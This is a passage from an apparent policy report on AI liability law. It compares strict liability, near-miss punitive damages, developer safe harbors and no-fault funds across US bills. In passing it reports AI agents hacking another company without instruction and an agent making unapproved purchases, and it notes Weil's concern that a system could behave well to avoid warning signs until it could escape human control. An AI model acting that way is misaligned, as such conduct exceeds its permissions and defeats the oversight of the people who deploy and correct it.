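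The extra award in each near miss should be U/N, where U is the part of the catastrophe's losses that the developer could never pay and N is the average number of near misses per catastrophe. The developer then pays an average of U per catastrophe, in instalments. In the epidemic case, a developer that can pay only $10 billion leaves $40 billion uncovered. The extra award should therefore be $40 million if there are 1,000 near misses for every such epidemic, or $4 billion if there are only ten.

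These awards would lead the developer to buy the $30 million safety measure described earlier, which cuts the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.2% to 0.1%. With 1,000 near misses per epidemic, that cut reduces near misses from two a year to one. The developer saves $40 million a year in punitive damages and $10 million in expected payments for the epidemic itself, which together equal the measure's full $50 million benefit to society. Without the punitive damages, it would save only $10 million and decline the measure.

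The method fails if near misses are too rare. Weil estimates that punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, but are unlikely to deter the most extreme risks if there are only ten. The table below applies his two ratios to a developer that can pay $10 billion and values each death at $10 million, close to the figures US agencies use.

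| Near misses per catastrophe | Extra award for a $50 billion epidemic | Extra award for a catastrophe that kills a million people |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $40 million | About $10 billion, the most the developer can pay |
| 10 | $4 billion | About $1 trillion, which no developer could pay |

Courts would have to estimate N with very little evidence, and an estimate of 10 instead of 1,000 would make the award a hundred times larger. The calculation also assumes that the measures that prevent near misses would prevent catastrophes, but a developer might train away the small, visible failures without reducing the large risk. Weil acknowledges the related danger that a system aware of its situation could behave well, and so give no warning, until it had a chance to escape human control.

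Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. States generally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct, so a careful developer would not owe them unless legislators changed the rule. The Constitution limits their size too. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation. If a near miss caused $20 million of harm, a punitive award of $40 million would probably survive an appeal, but one of $4 billion, 200 times the compensation, almost certainly would not. Courts would therefore struggle to impose these awards when near misses are rare, which is when each award has to be largest.

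### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

In July 2026 the institute published two model bills, which are templates with no force until a state enacts them. Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would declare frontier model development abnormally dangerous and require developers to compensate for catastrophic harm however careful they had been. The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months. Deaths from separate incidents count together if one developer's models caused them within a year.

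Under the ARCH Act, if one company built its model on another's, the two would be jointly and severally liable. Victims could collect the full damages from either company, and the two would then divide the cost. The Act would not make business customers, resellers, cloud hosts or ordinary users liable, though other laws might. A developer could not use a contract to shift the cost to them, and could not defend itself by showing that the model had acted on its own or contrary to its design.

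Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* covers smaller harms but requires more proof. It would classify frontier models and their outputs as products, which would settle the argument in *Garcia* over whether a chatbot's words can support a product liability claim. The developer would count as the manufacturer unless it could prove that someone else's unforeseeable changes to the model had caused the harm. Distributors and business users would share liability for a defective model if their own conduct contributed to the harm.

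The victim would still have to show a defect. Courts would consider whether a person could realistically have understood and stopped what the model was doing, how well the developer guarded against misuse, and how thoroughly it tested the model. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for six years, and if they failed to produce them, a court could infer that the missing records would have hurt their case. This would help the hacked company in the agent case prove its claim.

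### The AI LEAD Act and the CLAIM Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). It would create a federal right to sue AI developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or selling an unreasonably dangerous product. *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the senators' summary of the bill, lists the federal attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals, and classes of individuals as possible plaintiffs. Companies are not on that list, so the hacked company might have to rely on an attorney general or on state law.

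A business that uses an AI system would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It might also have to pay in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and could then try to recover the money from the developer. Claimants would have four years from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. The bill would override only state laws that conflict with it, and states could adopt stronger protections. The bill had not become law by 3 August 2026, when Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only the TAKE IT DOWN Act as enacted.

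Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. It would make it easier for third parties to sue when a developer's agents cause harm, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as draft legislation, so it is at an earlier stage than the AI LEAD Act. Trahan had also worked with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, on a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. If that override extended to liability, states could not use the Future of Life Institute's bills while it lasted.

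### The Senate's response to rogue agents

On 30 September 2026, Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents. He argued that agents are products and that anyone who makes them recklessly should answer for the damage, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The next day, he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the federal anti-hacking statute. Graham wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) that they had introduced the bill, but a day later LaCasse described it as a plan in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

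The senators want to amend the statute because it requires prosecutors to prove that somebody knowingly gained access without permission. No person at OpenAI told its agents to break into Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) that he would not bring such a charge under the present law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thought a charge was more plausible. He argued that the first company whose agents did this could say it had not known they were capable of it, but that after several incidents no other company can.

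Under the bill, as described in the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. The standard for developers is much closer to negligence than to the strict liability Weil wants.

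Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified at the hearing, went further and proposed letting victims sue developers and business users under the anti-hacking statute, with strict liability for death or serious physical injury, LaCasse reports. The other Republicans on the panel mostly stressed competition with China. The Trump administration also favours liability, but under existing law. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. But legal experts told Eastland that few precedents establish who pays for harm caused by a rogue agent or how careful a developer has to be.

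### Objections and replies

Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas doubts that judges and state governments have the expertise to apply AI liability consistently. Weil replies that strict liability requires less expertise, because courts would not have to judge whether a developer trained its model carefully, and states would not apply differing standards of care. This answers the objection well for ordinary damages under strict liability, but not for the institute's product bill, which would have judges and juries assess safety testing in detail. Near-miss awards would demand even more technical judgment, and Weil himself says that researchers still need to develop methods for estimating the risks.

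Courts are also slow. A developer may have replaced a model several times before a jury hears a case about it. The delay weakens deterrence only moderately if the developer still expects to pay. At 5% interest, $20 million due in five years is worth about $16 million today, and some courts add interest to the award. But a small company that has lost its data may not survive the wait, so it may have to settle for much less than it is owed.

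Proving causation remains difficult under strict liability, which removes only the need to prove carelessness. Weil concedes that liability works poorly when the chain of causes is long and complicated. Record-keeping rules make it easier to show what a model did, but records cannot show whether criminals would have succeeded without it. A legislature could let victims recover in proportion to the risk that the model added, though neither of the institute's bills does this. If the model raised the criminals' chance of success from 10% to 15%, it would account for a third of the risk, and the developer would owe a third of the $50 billion, or about $17 billion.

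Juries may overreact, especially after a frightening accident, because people who know that something went wrong tend to think it was easy to foresee. Strict liability reduces this problem because jurors no longer have to judge what the developer should have foreseen and can focus on the size of the loss. Near-miss awards would bring the problem back, since jurors would have to imagine a disaster that did not happen. Judges can reduce excessive awards, and the constitutional limit would stop the largest, but that limit also blocks some of the awards Weil's argument requires.

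Liability can encourage caution before a disaster happens. Developers that expect to pay damages will take precautions, and damages in near-miss cases would cost them money before the worst had happened. The objection that damages come too late has more force for risks that give no warning. If near misses turn out to be rare, Weil would consider requiring government approval before release, as the FDA does for drugs. He also accepts that liability does little to encourage safety research that benefits every developer, may push companies to move abroad, and is unlikely to deter governments.

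### The two cases under full liability

The agent case suits this approach well because the loss is small enough to pay and the victim is a stranger. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, fits the case almost exactly. The hacked company would have to show that a human who did what the agent did would be liable, and that neither the customer nor any firm that had adapted the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen the agent's conduct. The developer would then have to pay, and no one would need to prove which precaution it had missed. The epidemic case falls outside the bill because the criminals intended the harm.

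| Proposal | Agent case ($20 million) | Epidemic case ($50 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | No claim, unless the attack disrupts critical infrastructure or forms part of a loss above $1 billion | Developer strictly liable if victims prove that the model caused the epidemic |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Developer liable if the agent was defective; the customer may be too | Developer liable if victims prove both a defect and causation |
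| Rhode Island Senate Bill 358 | Developer liable if the customer could not have foreseen the attack | No claim, because the criminals intended the harm |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developer liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and should have known that the agent could hack | No claim, unless the criminals used an agent to hack |

The hacked company might still not recover all of its $20 million, because the institute's product bill keeps the usual rule against compensating strangers for purely financial loss, which could exclude lost sales. An amended anti-hacking statute might help the company more, since the current one already counts revenue lost when service is interrupted.

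The victims in the epidemic case would lose under all four proposals if the model raised the criminals' chance of success from 10% to 15%. If it raised the chance from 1% to 15%, they could probably prove causation, and the ARCH Act would require the developer to compensate them however careful it had been. A developer with $10 billion would then pay at most 20 cents for each dollar of loss. Earlier near-miss awards might have made the epidemic less likely, but they would not help its victims, because most of the money would have gone to the earlier plaintiffs.

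## The case for shielding developers who meet safety conditions

Weil wants lawsuits to push developers toward safety, while Dean Ball, a policy researcher at the Mercatus Center, would protect developers from some lawsuits if they pass outside audits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary audits by licensed private certifiers. Developers that pass would be immune from tort claims over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. California and Illinois have both considered bills that offered developers a conditional shield, but both enacted laws on audits without the shield.

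### Why Ball would take misuse away from the courts

Ball would leave most of tort law alone. If a model escaped from its developer's test environment and began defrauding strangers, he thinks the developer should probably be liable. He also expects tort law to work reasonably well for harm caused by the businesses and individuals who use AI. But he objects to suits against developers over what their customers choose to do with a model.

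Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. A power company can be strictly liable if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but nobody can sue it over a crime a customer committed using electricity. People defrauded over the phone cannot sue the phone company. Almost every activity, including harmful ones, depends on these services, so no company could afford to pay for all their misuse. American law deals with that harm through statutes and regulation instead, and Ball points out that these industries are among the country's most heavily regulated.

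Ball doubts that the usual defense, that a misuse was unforeseeable, would protect developers. People can misuse a railroad in only so many ways, he argues, but intelligence is involved in everything people do, so it is hard to name a harm that the maker of an intelligent machine could not foresee. He sees this as a reason not to apply the foreseeability test to such cases.

Developers can do more than utilities to prevent misuse, which weakens the comparison between them. A phone company has to serve almost everyone and does not listen to calls, whereas a developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks for which only developers can take primary responsibility. His comparison therefore supports protecting developers that do these things well more than it supports protecting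 all developers.

Ball also thinks courts would set safety standards badly. Judges and juries with no special knowledge would decide the first ones, in whichever cases happened to reach trial. Lawyers would tend to sue the richest company involved, even if another was more to blame. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business used Manus in a way that hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however small its part in the harm. He fears that one bad ruling could delay American developers by months in their competition with China.

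Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, have a further worry because a company that keeps its model on its own servers can always add safeguards that they cannot. Ball therefore expects any liability rule to amount to strict liability for open models. Negligence law requires reasonable care rather than the most care possible, so Ball overstates what it demands. Still, a jury might well decide that releasing a dangerous model openly was unreasonable in itself.

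### Licensed private certifiers

Under Ball's scheme, a legislature creates a commission of officials and outside experts. The commission licenses private certifiers that have the necessary technical and legal skill and are independent of the AI industry. Each certifier publishes standards for safety and security. A developer chooses a certifier, which audits it once a year. While the certificate lasts, nobody can sue the developer in tort for harm from other people's misuse, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. People can still bring claims under other laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection.

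Ball prefers private certifiers to a government regulator partly because he expects good audits to rely on AI tools, and agencies are slow to adopt new technology. Congress also underfunds programs that both parties support, such as the enforcement of export controls on AI chips. A single regulator would attract lobbying from every profession that AI threatens, including lawyers and doctors. Several certifiers could try different methods, and one might specialize in open-weight models. Ball took much of this from a paper on "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that would choose a certifier.

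A conditional shield can lead developers to take precautions that they would otherwise skip. Under strict liability without a shield, a developer that could pay for the whole epidemic buys the $30 million safety measure described earlier only if victims would have at least a 60% chance of winning in court. If certifiers require the measure, buying it lets the developer avoid the whole 0.2% yearly risk of paying. That protection is worth up to $100 million a year, so the developer buys the measure if victims would have at least a 30% chance of winning. Negligence law can create the same incentive, but only if developers can guess which precautions a court will later expect, whereas a certifier tells them in advance what it requires.

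However, a shield is worth only as much to a developer as the liability it removes. If the epidemic victims could not prove causation, the developer would have no reason to pay $30 million for protection from their claims. Protection from smaller, more frequent claims, such as those over fraud or hacking, would probably give developers more reason to join. Ball adds that corporate customers may value the certificate itself.

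Ball would accept weaker versions of the shield. In one, developers would be fully immune only below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage or a set number of deaths. Above it, courts would either presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless victims proved otherwise, or give the developer no protection. In another, the presumption would replace immunity in all cases, though he expects some developers would then decline to join.

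The threshold would restore the epidemic victims' right to sue. The hacked company in the agent case should have that right even under full immunity, because the customer asked for routine work and did not misuse the agent. The developer would no doubt reply that giving the agent so much access was a kind of misuse, so a statute would need to define misuse carefully.

### California's SB 813

The first version of California's SB 813 resembled Ball's scheme but protected more people. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), an analysis of the bill, certification would have been a defense to any claim for personal injury or property damage except one for intentional misconduct. The defense applied whether or not the harm came from misuse, and it covered businesses that used a certified system as well as its developer. The analysis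 gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software, sends its vehicles out anyway and kills a pedestrian. Under that version of the bill, the pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the developer.

Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill and hoped to become one of the certifiers. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, complaining that its criteria were vague and that it excluded industry from the certifying bodies. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, also opposed it. They argued that a company could already cite its compliance with good standards in court, and that victims should not lose their claims because a company had complied with poor ones.

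In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defense with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a victim could rebut by introducing evidence to the contrary. The presumption would have changed little in a negligence suit, where the victim has to produce evidence of carelessness anyway. A presumption helps a defendant much more if the law demands stronger evidence to defeat it, as the vaccine law sometimes does.

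The presumption was later dropped too. A committee held the bill from May 2025 until January 2026, when the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) summarized a new version and listed no protection from liability among its provisions. TechNet, a technology trade group, now objected that the scheme "lacks clear incentives". LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that the bill passed 39 to 0 in the Senate and 67 to 6 in the Assembly, and that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026.

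The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". No developer has to hire one, and McNerney's office called the framework voluntary and flexible in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the agency's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Courts would probably have treated such an audit much the same way without the law. With the shield gone, developers will seek an audit only if their customers, insurers or investors want one, or if they expect it to help them in court.

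### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a narrower federal shield in June 2025. Her Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would protect a developer when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or engineer, uses its product to serve a client and the product makes an error. The developer would lose this protection if it acted recklessly or committed willful misconduct.

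The bill requires more disclosure than most. Before release, the developer must publish a technical description of the product, including its training data, test results and limitations. It must also publish the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including those hidden from users. It may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and it must justify each redaction in writing. After releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault, it has 30 days to update these documents. If it misses the deadline and somebody is hurt as a result, it cannot claim immunity for that harm.

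Clients could still sue the professionals they hired, who would remain responsible for checking the AI's work, according to *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025). But the immunity also covers claims by people who aren't clients. If a bridge fell because an engineer relied on an AI system's faulty calculation, a passer-by hurt in the collapse could sue the engineer but not the developer.

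The bill would not affect the epidemic case, and it would affect the agent case only if the customer were a licensed professional working for a client. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), lists no cosponsors and no action after the day Lummis introduced the bill.

### Illinois SB 3444, clause by clause

In February 2026 Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). The bill offered frontier developers a shield against the largest claims and required much less in return than Ball would. It applied to anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million worth of computing.

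The shield covered only "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model also had to have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through conduct of its own that involved no meaningful human intervention and would be a crime if a person did it.

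A developer would have lost the shield if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness generally means knowing of a serious risk and ignoring it, so a developer that failed to notice an obvious danger would have kept its protection, even if it was grossly negligent. Ball would let victims sue in that situation.

The hacked company in the agent case could have sued a careless developer, because $20 million is far below the threshold. The epidemic victims could not have sued if the criminals had used the model to make a biological weapon. If an agent had caused $1 billion of damage by hacking on its own, its victims could not have sued either.

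Ball's optional threshold does the opposite, removing or weakening protection when the harm is very large. Under SB 3444, a careless developer could have owed $900 million for an attack that did $900 million of damage, but nothing for one that did $1.1 billion. In a borderline case, the developer would have had a reason to argue that its model did more damage than the victims claimed. The prospect of enormous claims also gives developers their main financial reason to guard against catastrophes, though a defender of the bill could say that only claims of that size threaten to bankrupt a developer.

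To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety and security protocol on its website and follow it until the model's release. The protocol had to summarize how the developer tested for critical harm, which results would concern it, how it reduced the risks, and how it protected unreleased models from theft. It also had to say whether the developer used outside evaluators, though the developer didn't have to use any. On release, the developer had to publish a transparency report summarizing its test results and what it had done about any risks. It could redact trade secrets and other proprietary information from both documents.

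These duties had several gaps. The protocol had to describe how the developer would monitor a model it was running for customers, but the developer had to follow the protocol only before release, so it could keep the shield without doing the monitoring. A developer could also skip both documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated. The bill set no level of risk at which a developer had to hold a model back.

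A developer that had written a similar protocol could also have qualified by agreeing to follow the safety requirements in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Or it could have signed an agreement giving a federal agency access to its models for testing, and filed a certificate with the state's attorney general. The agency had to be free to release information about its evaluations of publicly released models, but the developer did not have to pass those evaluations. Compliance with another state's substantially similar framework would have counted too. The Act, including the shield, would have stopped applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers.

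The bill banned false statements in the certificate but set no penalty for them. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reported that the bill had no measure to enforce the safety plan. A developer that broke its own protocol before release would have lost the shield, but only after a catastrophe and only if the victims could prove the breach.

### The end of the Illinois shield

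OpenAI backed SB 3444 because, a spokesperson told Wired, its approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill in April 2026, and its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anat Lior, an expert on AI liability at Drexel University, told Munis that proving an intentional harm involving AI would be very hard. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

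OpenAI changed course in May. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote in testimony to the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. She said OpenAI had supported the bill as a step toward consistent national standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence on the shield for an endorsement. This is not very convincing. The bill's sponsor had described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI", and its publication duties were only conditions for getting the shield, so a developer that did not want the shield could have ignored them.

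The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, the last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026). By then OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed a different bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 2028 they must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance, and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

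Levi and colleagues do not mention a liability shield among the law's provisions. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so victims cannot sue over a missed audit alone. But a published report listing a developer's failures could help them show negligence in an ordinary tort suit.

Two leading developers endorsed the compulsory audits in Illinois's SB 315 without getting a shield, which weakens the argument that legislators have to offer a shield to get audits. Ball's bargain could still go further than SB 315 by giving certifiers the power to write the safety standards, whereas the Illinois auditors check whether a developer has followed the law and its own plan. Developers might resist handing over that power unless they got something valuable in return.

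The table shows how each shield would affect the two hypothetical cases, assuming that the victims could otherwise prove their claims.

| Proposal | What the developer must do | Agent case ($20 million) | Epidemic case ($50 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's full safe harbor | Pass a yearly audit by a licensed certifier | Claim survives, because the customer misused nothing | No claim, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent |
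| Ball's version with a $500 million threshold | The same | Claim survives | Claim survives, perhaps against a presumption of reasonable care |
| SB 813, March 2025 version | Have the model certified | No claim, unless the misconduct was intentional | No claim, unless the misconduct was intentional |
| SB 813 as enacted | Nothing; audits are voluntary | Claim survives; an audit counts as evidence | Claim survives; an audit counts as evidence |
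| RISE Act | Publish and update technical documents | Claim survives, unless the customer was a professional serving a client | Claim survives |
| SB 3444 | Publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, or use another route | Claim survives | No claim, unless the developer acted intentionally or recklessly |

### Preemption as another route to a shield

Congress could protect developers more simply by overriding the state laws under which victims sue. In *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California's AI rules*, an article excerpted on McNerney's website, Ball said the "lowest-hanging fruit" for the industry to unite behind was a federal standard that shielded developers from most liability. By May 2026, attempts at sweeping preemption had been under way for a year, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*.

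When a federal statute overrides state law, a few words can determine how much victims lose. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on certain state boat-safety laws and regulations did not block a tort suit. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that a ban on state "requirements" for medical devices that differ from federal ones did block such suits, because tort law also imposes requirements on manufacturers.

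The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 asked Congress to stop states from penalizing developers for third parties' unlawful use of their models. If courts treated damages as a penalty, every developer would get, without an audit, the protection that Ball would reserve for certified developers. The epidemic victims would then lose their claims against the developer. The hacked company would probably keep its claim, because the customer in the agent case did nothing unlawful.

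The effect of the three-year override in Obernolte and Trahan's draft, the Great American AI Act, also depends on its wording. It would leave ordinary negligence and product liability claims intact if it covered only statutes written for AI, but both the hacked company and the epidemic victims could lose their state claims if it covered state requirements in general. The draft's prospects looked doubtful in June, when Transformer ran the headline *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

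Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating another bill. According to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), it would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published the text by 14 September. The bill's duty of care could help or hurt victims. If the override left tort law in place, courts could treat a breach of the federal duty as evidence of negligence. If the override covered tort law and only the government could enforce the duty, the epidemic victims would have no claim against the developer.

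### Whether the conditions would be strict enough

Certifiers that compete for customers may compete by being lenient. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis warned of a race to the bottom. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave high ratings to risky securities whose issuers were paying them. To discourage leniency, Ball would let the commission revoke a certifier's license if it ignores violations and one of its developers causes a major harm. Every developer it certified would then lose protection, which gives careful developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers.

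A commission might hesitate to carry out this threat, particularly if it shared Ball's worry about losing ground to China. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so one certifier could easily have most of them as customers, and revoking its license would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once. Also, if revocation removed protection only from that day on, people hurt by the failure that prompted it would still be unable to sue. A statute could restore their claims, but this would make the shield less dependable for developers.

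Even an honest certifier may not know what to test for. According to the committee's analysis, no certification process can anticipate every risk of a complex AI system, and a certified developer would have little financial reason to look for dangers the certification didn't cover. Businesses using a certified system might avoid looking for problems so that nobody could later show they had known of one. Ball concedes that some technical questions have no good answers yet, but replies that any regulator would face the same difficulty and that competing certifiers could improve their methods faster than a government agency.

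That is a fair argument for having certifiers, but a weaker one for immunity. If a safety test turns out to have a weakness, a court can still compensate the person harmed, whereas a full shield would leave that person to bear the loss from the certifier's mistake. Ball's presumption of reasonable care would handle this better, because a victim could rebut it by showing that the test missed something a careful developer would have caught.

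Lior and Weil's objection that the conditions are too easy to meet applies mainly to SB 3444, where a developer could qualify largely by publishing its own plan. A published plan still helps victims, because they can use a developer's disregard for its own warnings as evidence of recklessness. But this gives the developer a reason to write vague warnings, and SB 3444 required only a high-level summary. Ball's scheme is stricter because someone other than the developer writes the standards and checks compliance every year. However, developers can refuse to join, and those with the most to hide from an auditor are the most likely to refuse. They would remain liable under ordinary tort law, which Ball considers a poor way to govern misuse.

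## The case for paying victims from a no-fault fund

A safe harbor does not compensate victims, and even under the strict liability that Weil wants, victims have to find out whose model harmed them and prove that it caused the injury to win a lawsuit. Several scholars would instead pay victims from a common fund, much as the United States does for vaccine injuries. They agree that victims should not have to prove fault, but disagree about who should pay, which injuries should count, and whether victims should keep the right to sue.

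### Why victims might do better without a trial

In early 2025 an OpenAI agent called Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without his permission. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, uses incidents like this to show how negligence law can fail people. OpenAI had built a safeguard against unapproved purchases, and the safeguard's failure alone doesn't prove that the company was careless. The reporter had also logged the agent in to his grocery account, so OpenAI could have blamed him.

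In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, plaintiffs who are even 1% at fault recover nothing. In 33 other states, they recover nothing once their share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%, depending on the state. The hacked company in the agent case could also recover nothing if it had left a known security flaw unrepaired. A no-fault fund would pay victims without determining anyone's share of the fault.

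A fund can also pay before anyone works out which of several firms was responsible. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from the United States. If the chatbot misinforms a patient, the local company may well be liable, but what the American developer owes is legally unsettled. If the local company went bankrupt, the patient would have to sue the developer abroad, and it might owe nothing.

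Technical evidence is another obstacle. Robert Rabin, a Stanford law professor, expects disputes over self-driving cars to concern "highly complex and esoteric alleged engineering failures", according to Stanford Lawyer's *Stanford Law Professor Robert Rabin*. In medicine, the records may not show whether a patient got worse because the AI's advice was bad, because the patient ignored it, or because the disease progressed. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, an economics paper from June 2026, finds that when records are this coarse, there may be no liability rule that gives everyone the right incentives. Making the developer pay whenever a patient gets worse encourages good advice but also compensates patients who skipped their treatment. A fund would also struggle to tell these causes apart, but it would spare patients the cost of a trial.

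Sie's *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation* adds an argument from principle. On this view, tort law exists so that people can hold those who wronged them to account. If no doctor or company breached a duty to the patient, nobody wronged the patient, and judges should not stretch the law to find a defendant. The patient still needs money, so a separate program should provide it. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett's *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021) had already argued that medical AI strengthens the case for such programs. Sie's argument works well for injuries that nobody could have prevented with reasonable care, but it gives no reason to take away a patient's claim against a careless developer.

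### Who would pay, and who could still sue

Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, proposes that the state pay, but only for harm from AI that companies are testing in a regulatory sandbox. In a sandbox, a regulator suspends some of the usual rules and supervises companies as they try out new products in real conditions. Tran argues that the state helps create the risk by designing and supervising the tests, and so owes compensation to people the tests hurt. Public money would also protect small companies in poorer countries from claims they could not afford.

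Neither reason applies to most frontier development. Frontier developers are large companies, and OpenAI was running its own test when its models broke into Hugging Face. Tran's 2026 paper acknowledges that state funding could leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits. It notes that few scholars favor full state funding unless the government is closely involved in creating the risk, as in a sandbox.

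Industry funding is more common in these proposals. *Compensation at the Crossroads* (Pearl, 2019) proposes a sales tax on each fully self-driving car, split between the buyer and seller because both benefit from the technology. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) builds on Pearl's work and proposes "AI guarantee schemes" modeled on the funds that repay depositors when a bank fails. Only the AI industry would pay, because the schemes are meant to change its behavior. Tran's 2026 paper surveys arrangements that spread losses across borders, including layered cover in which private insurers pay first, national funds second and groups of states last. It does not recommend a particular design.

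Pearl would make victims apply to the fund before suing, but they could refuse its offer and go to court. Anyone who accepted would give up claims against the car's manufacturer, designer and programmer, but could still sue others, such as a human driver who contributed to the crash. Erdélyi and Erdélyi adopt the same waiver. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would go further and override all state tort claims for the injuries his scheme covers, as part of a federal law modeled on workers' compensation. Pearl's rule is better for victims with strong evidence of carelessness, but it gives developers less certainty than Logue's.

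| Proposal | Who pays in | Which injuries count | What victims must show | Can they still sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran (2025) | The state | Harm from AI tests in a sandbox | That the test harmed them, but no fault or defect | Undecided |
| Sie | Manufacturers, if it follows the vaccine program | Patients' injuries from medical AI | That the AI harmed them, but no fault | Yes, if they refuse the award, as in the vaccine program |
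| Pearl | Buyers and sellers of self-driving cars | Injury or death in crashes of fully self-driving cars | Their injury and its cost | Yes, if they refuse the award |
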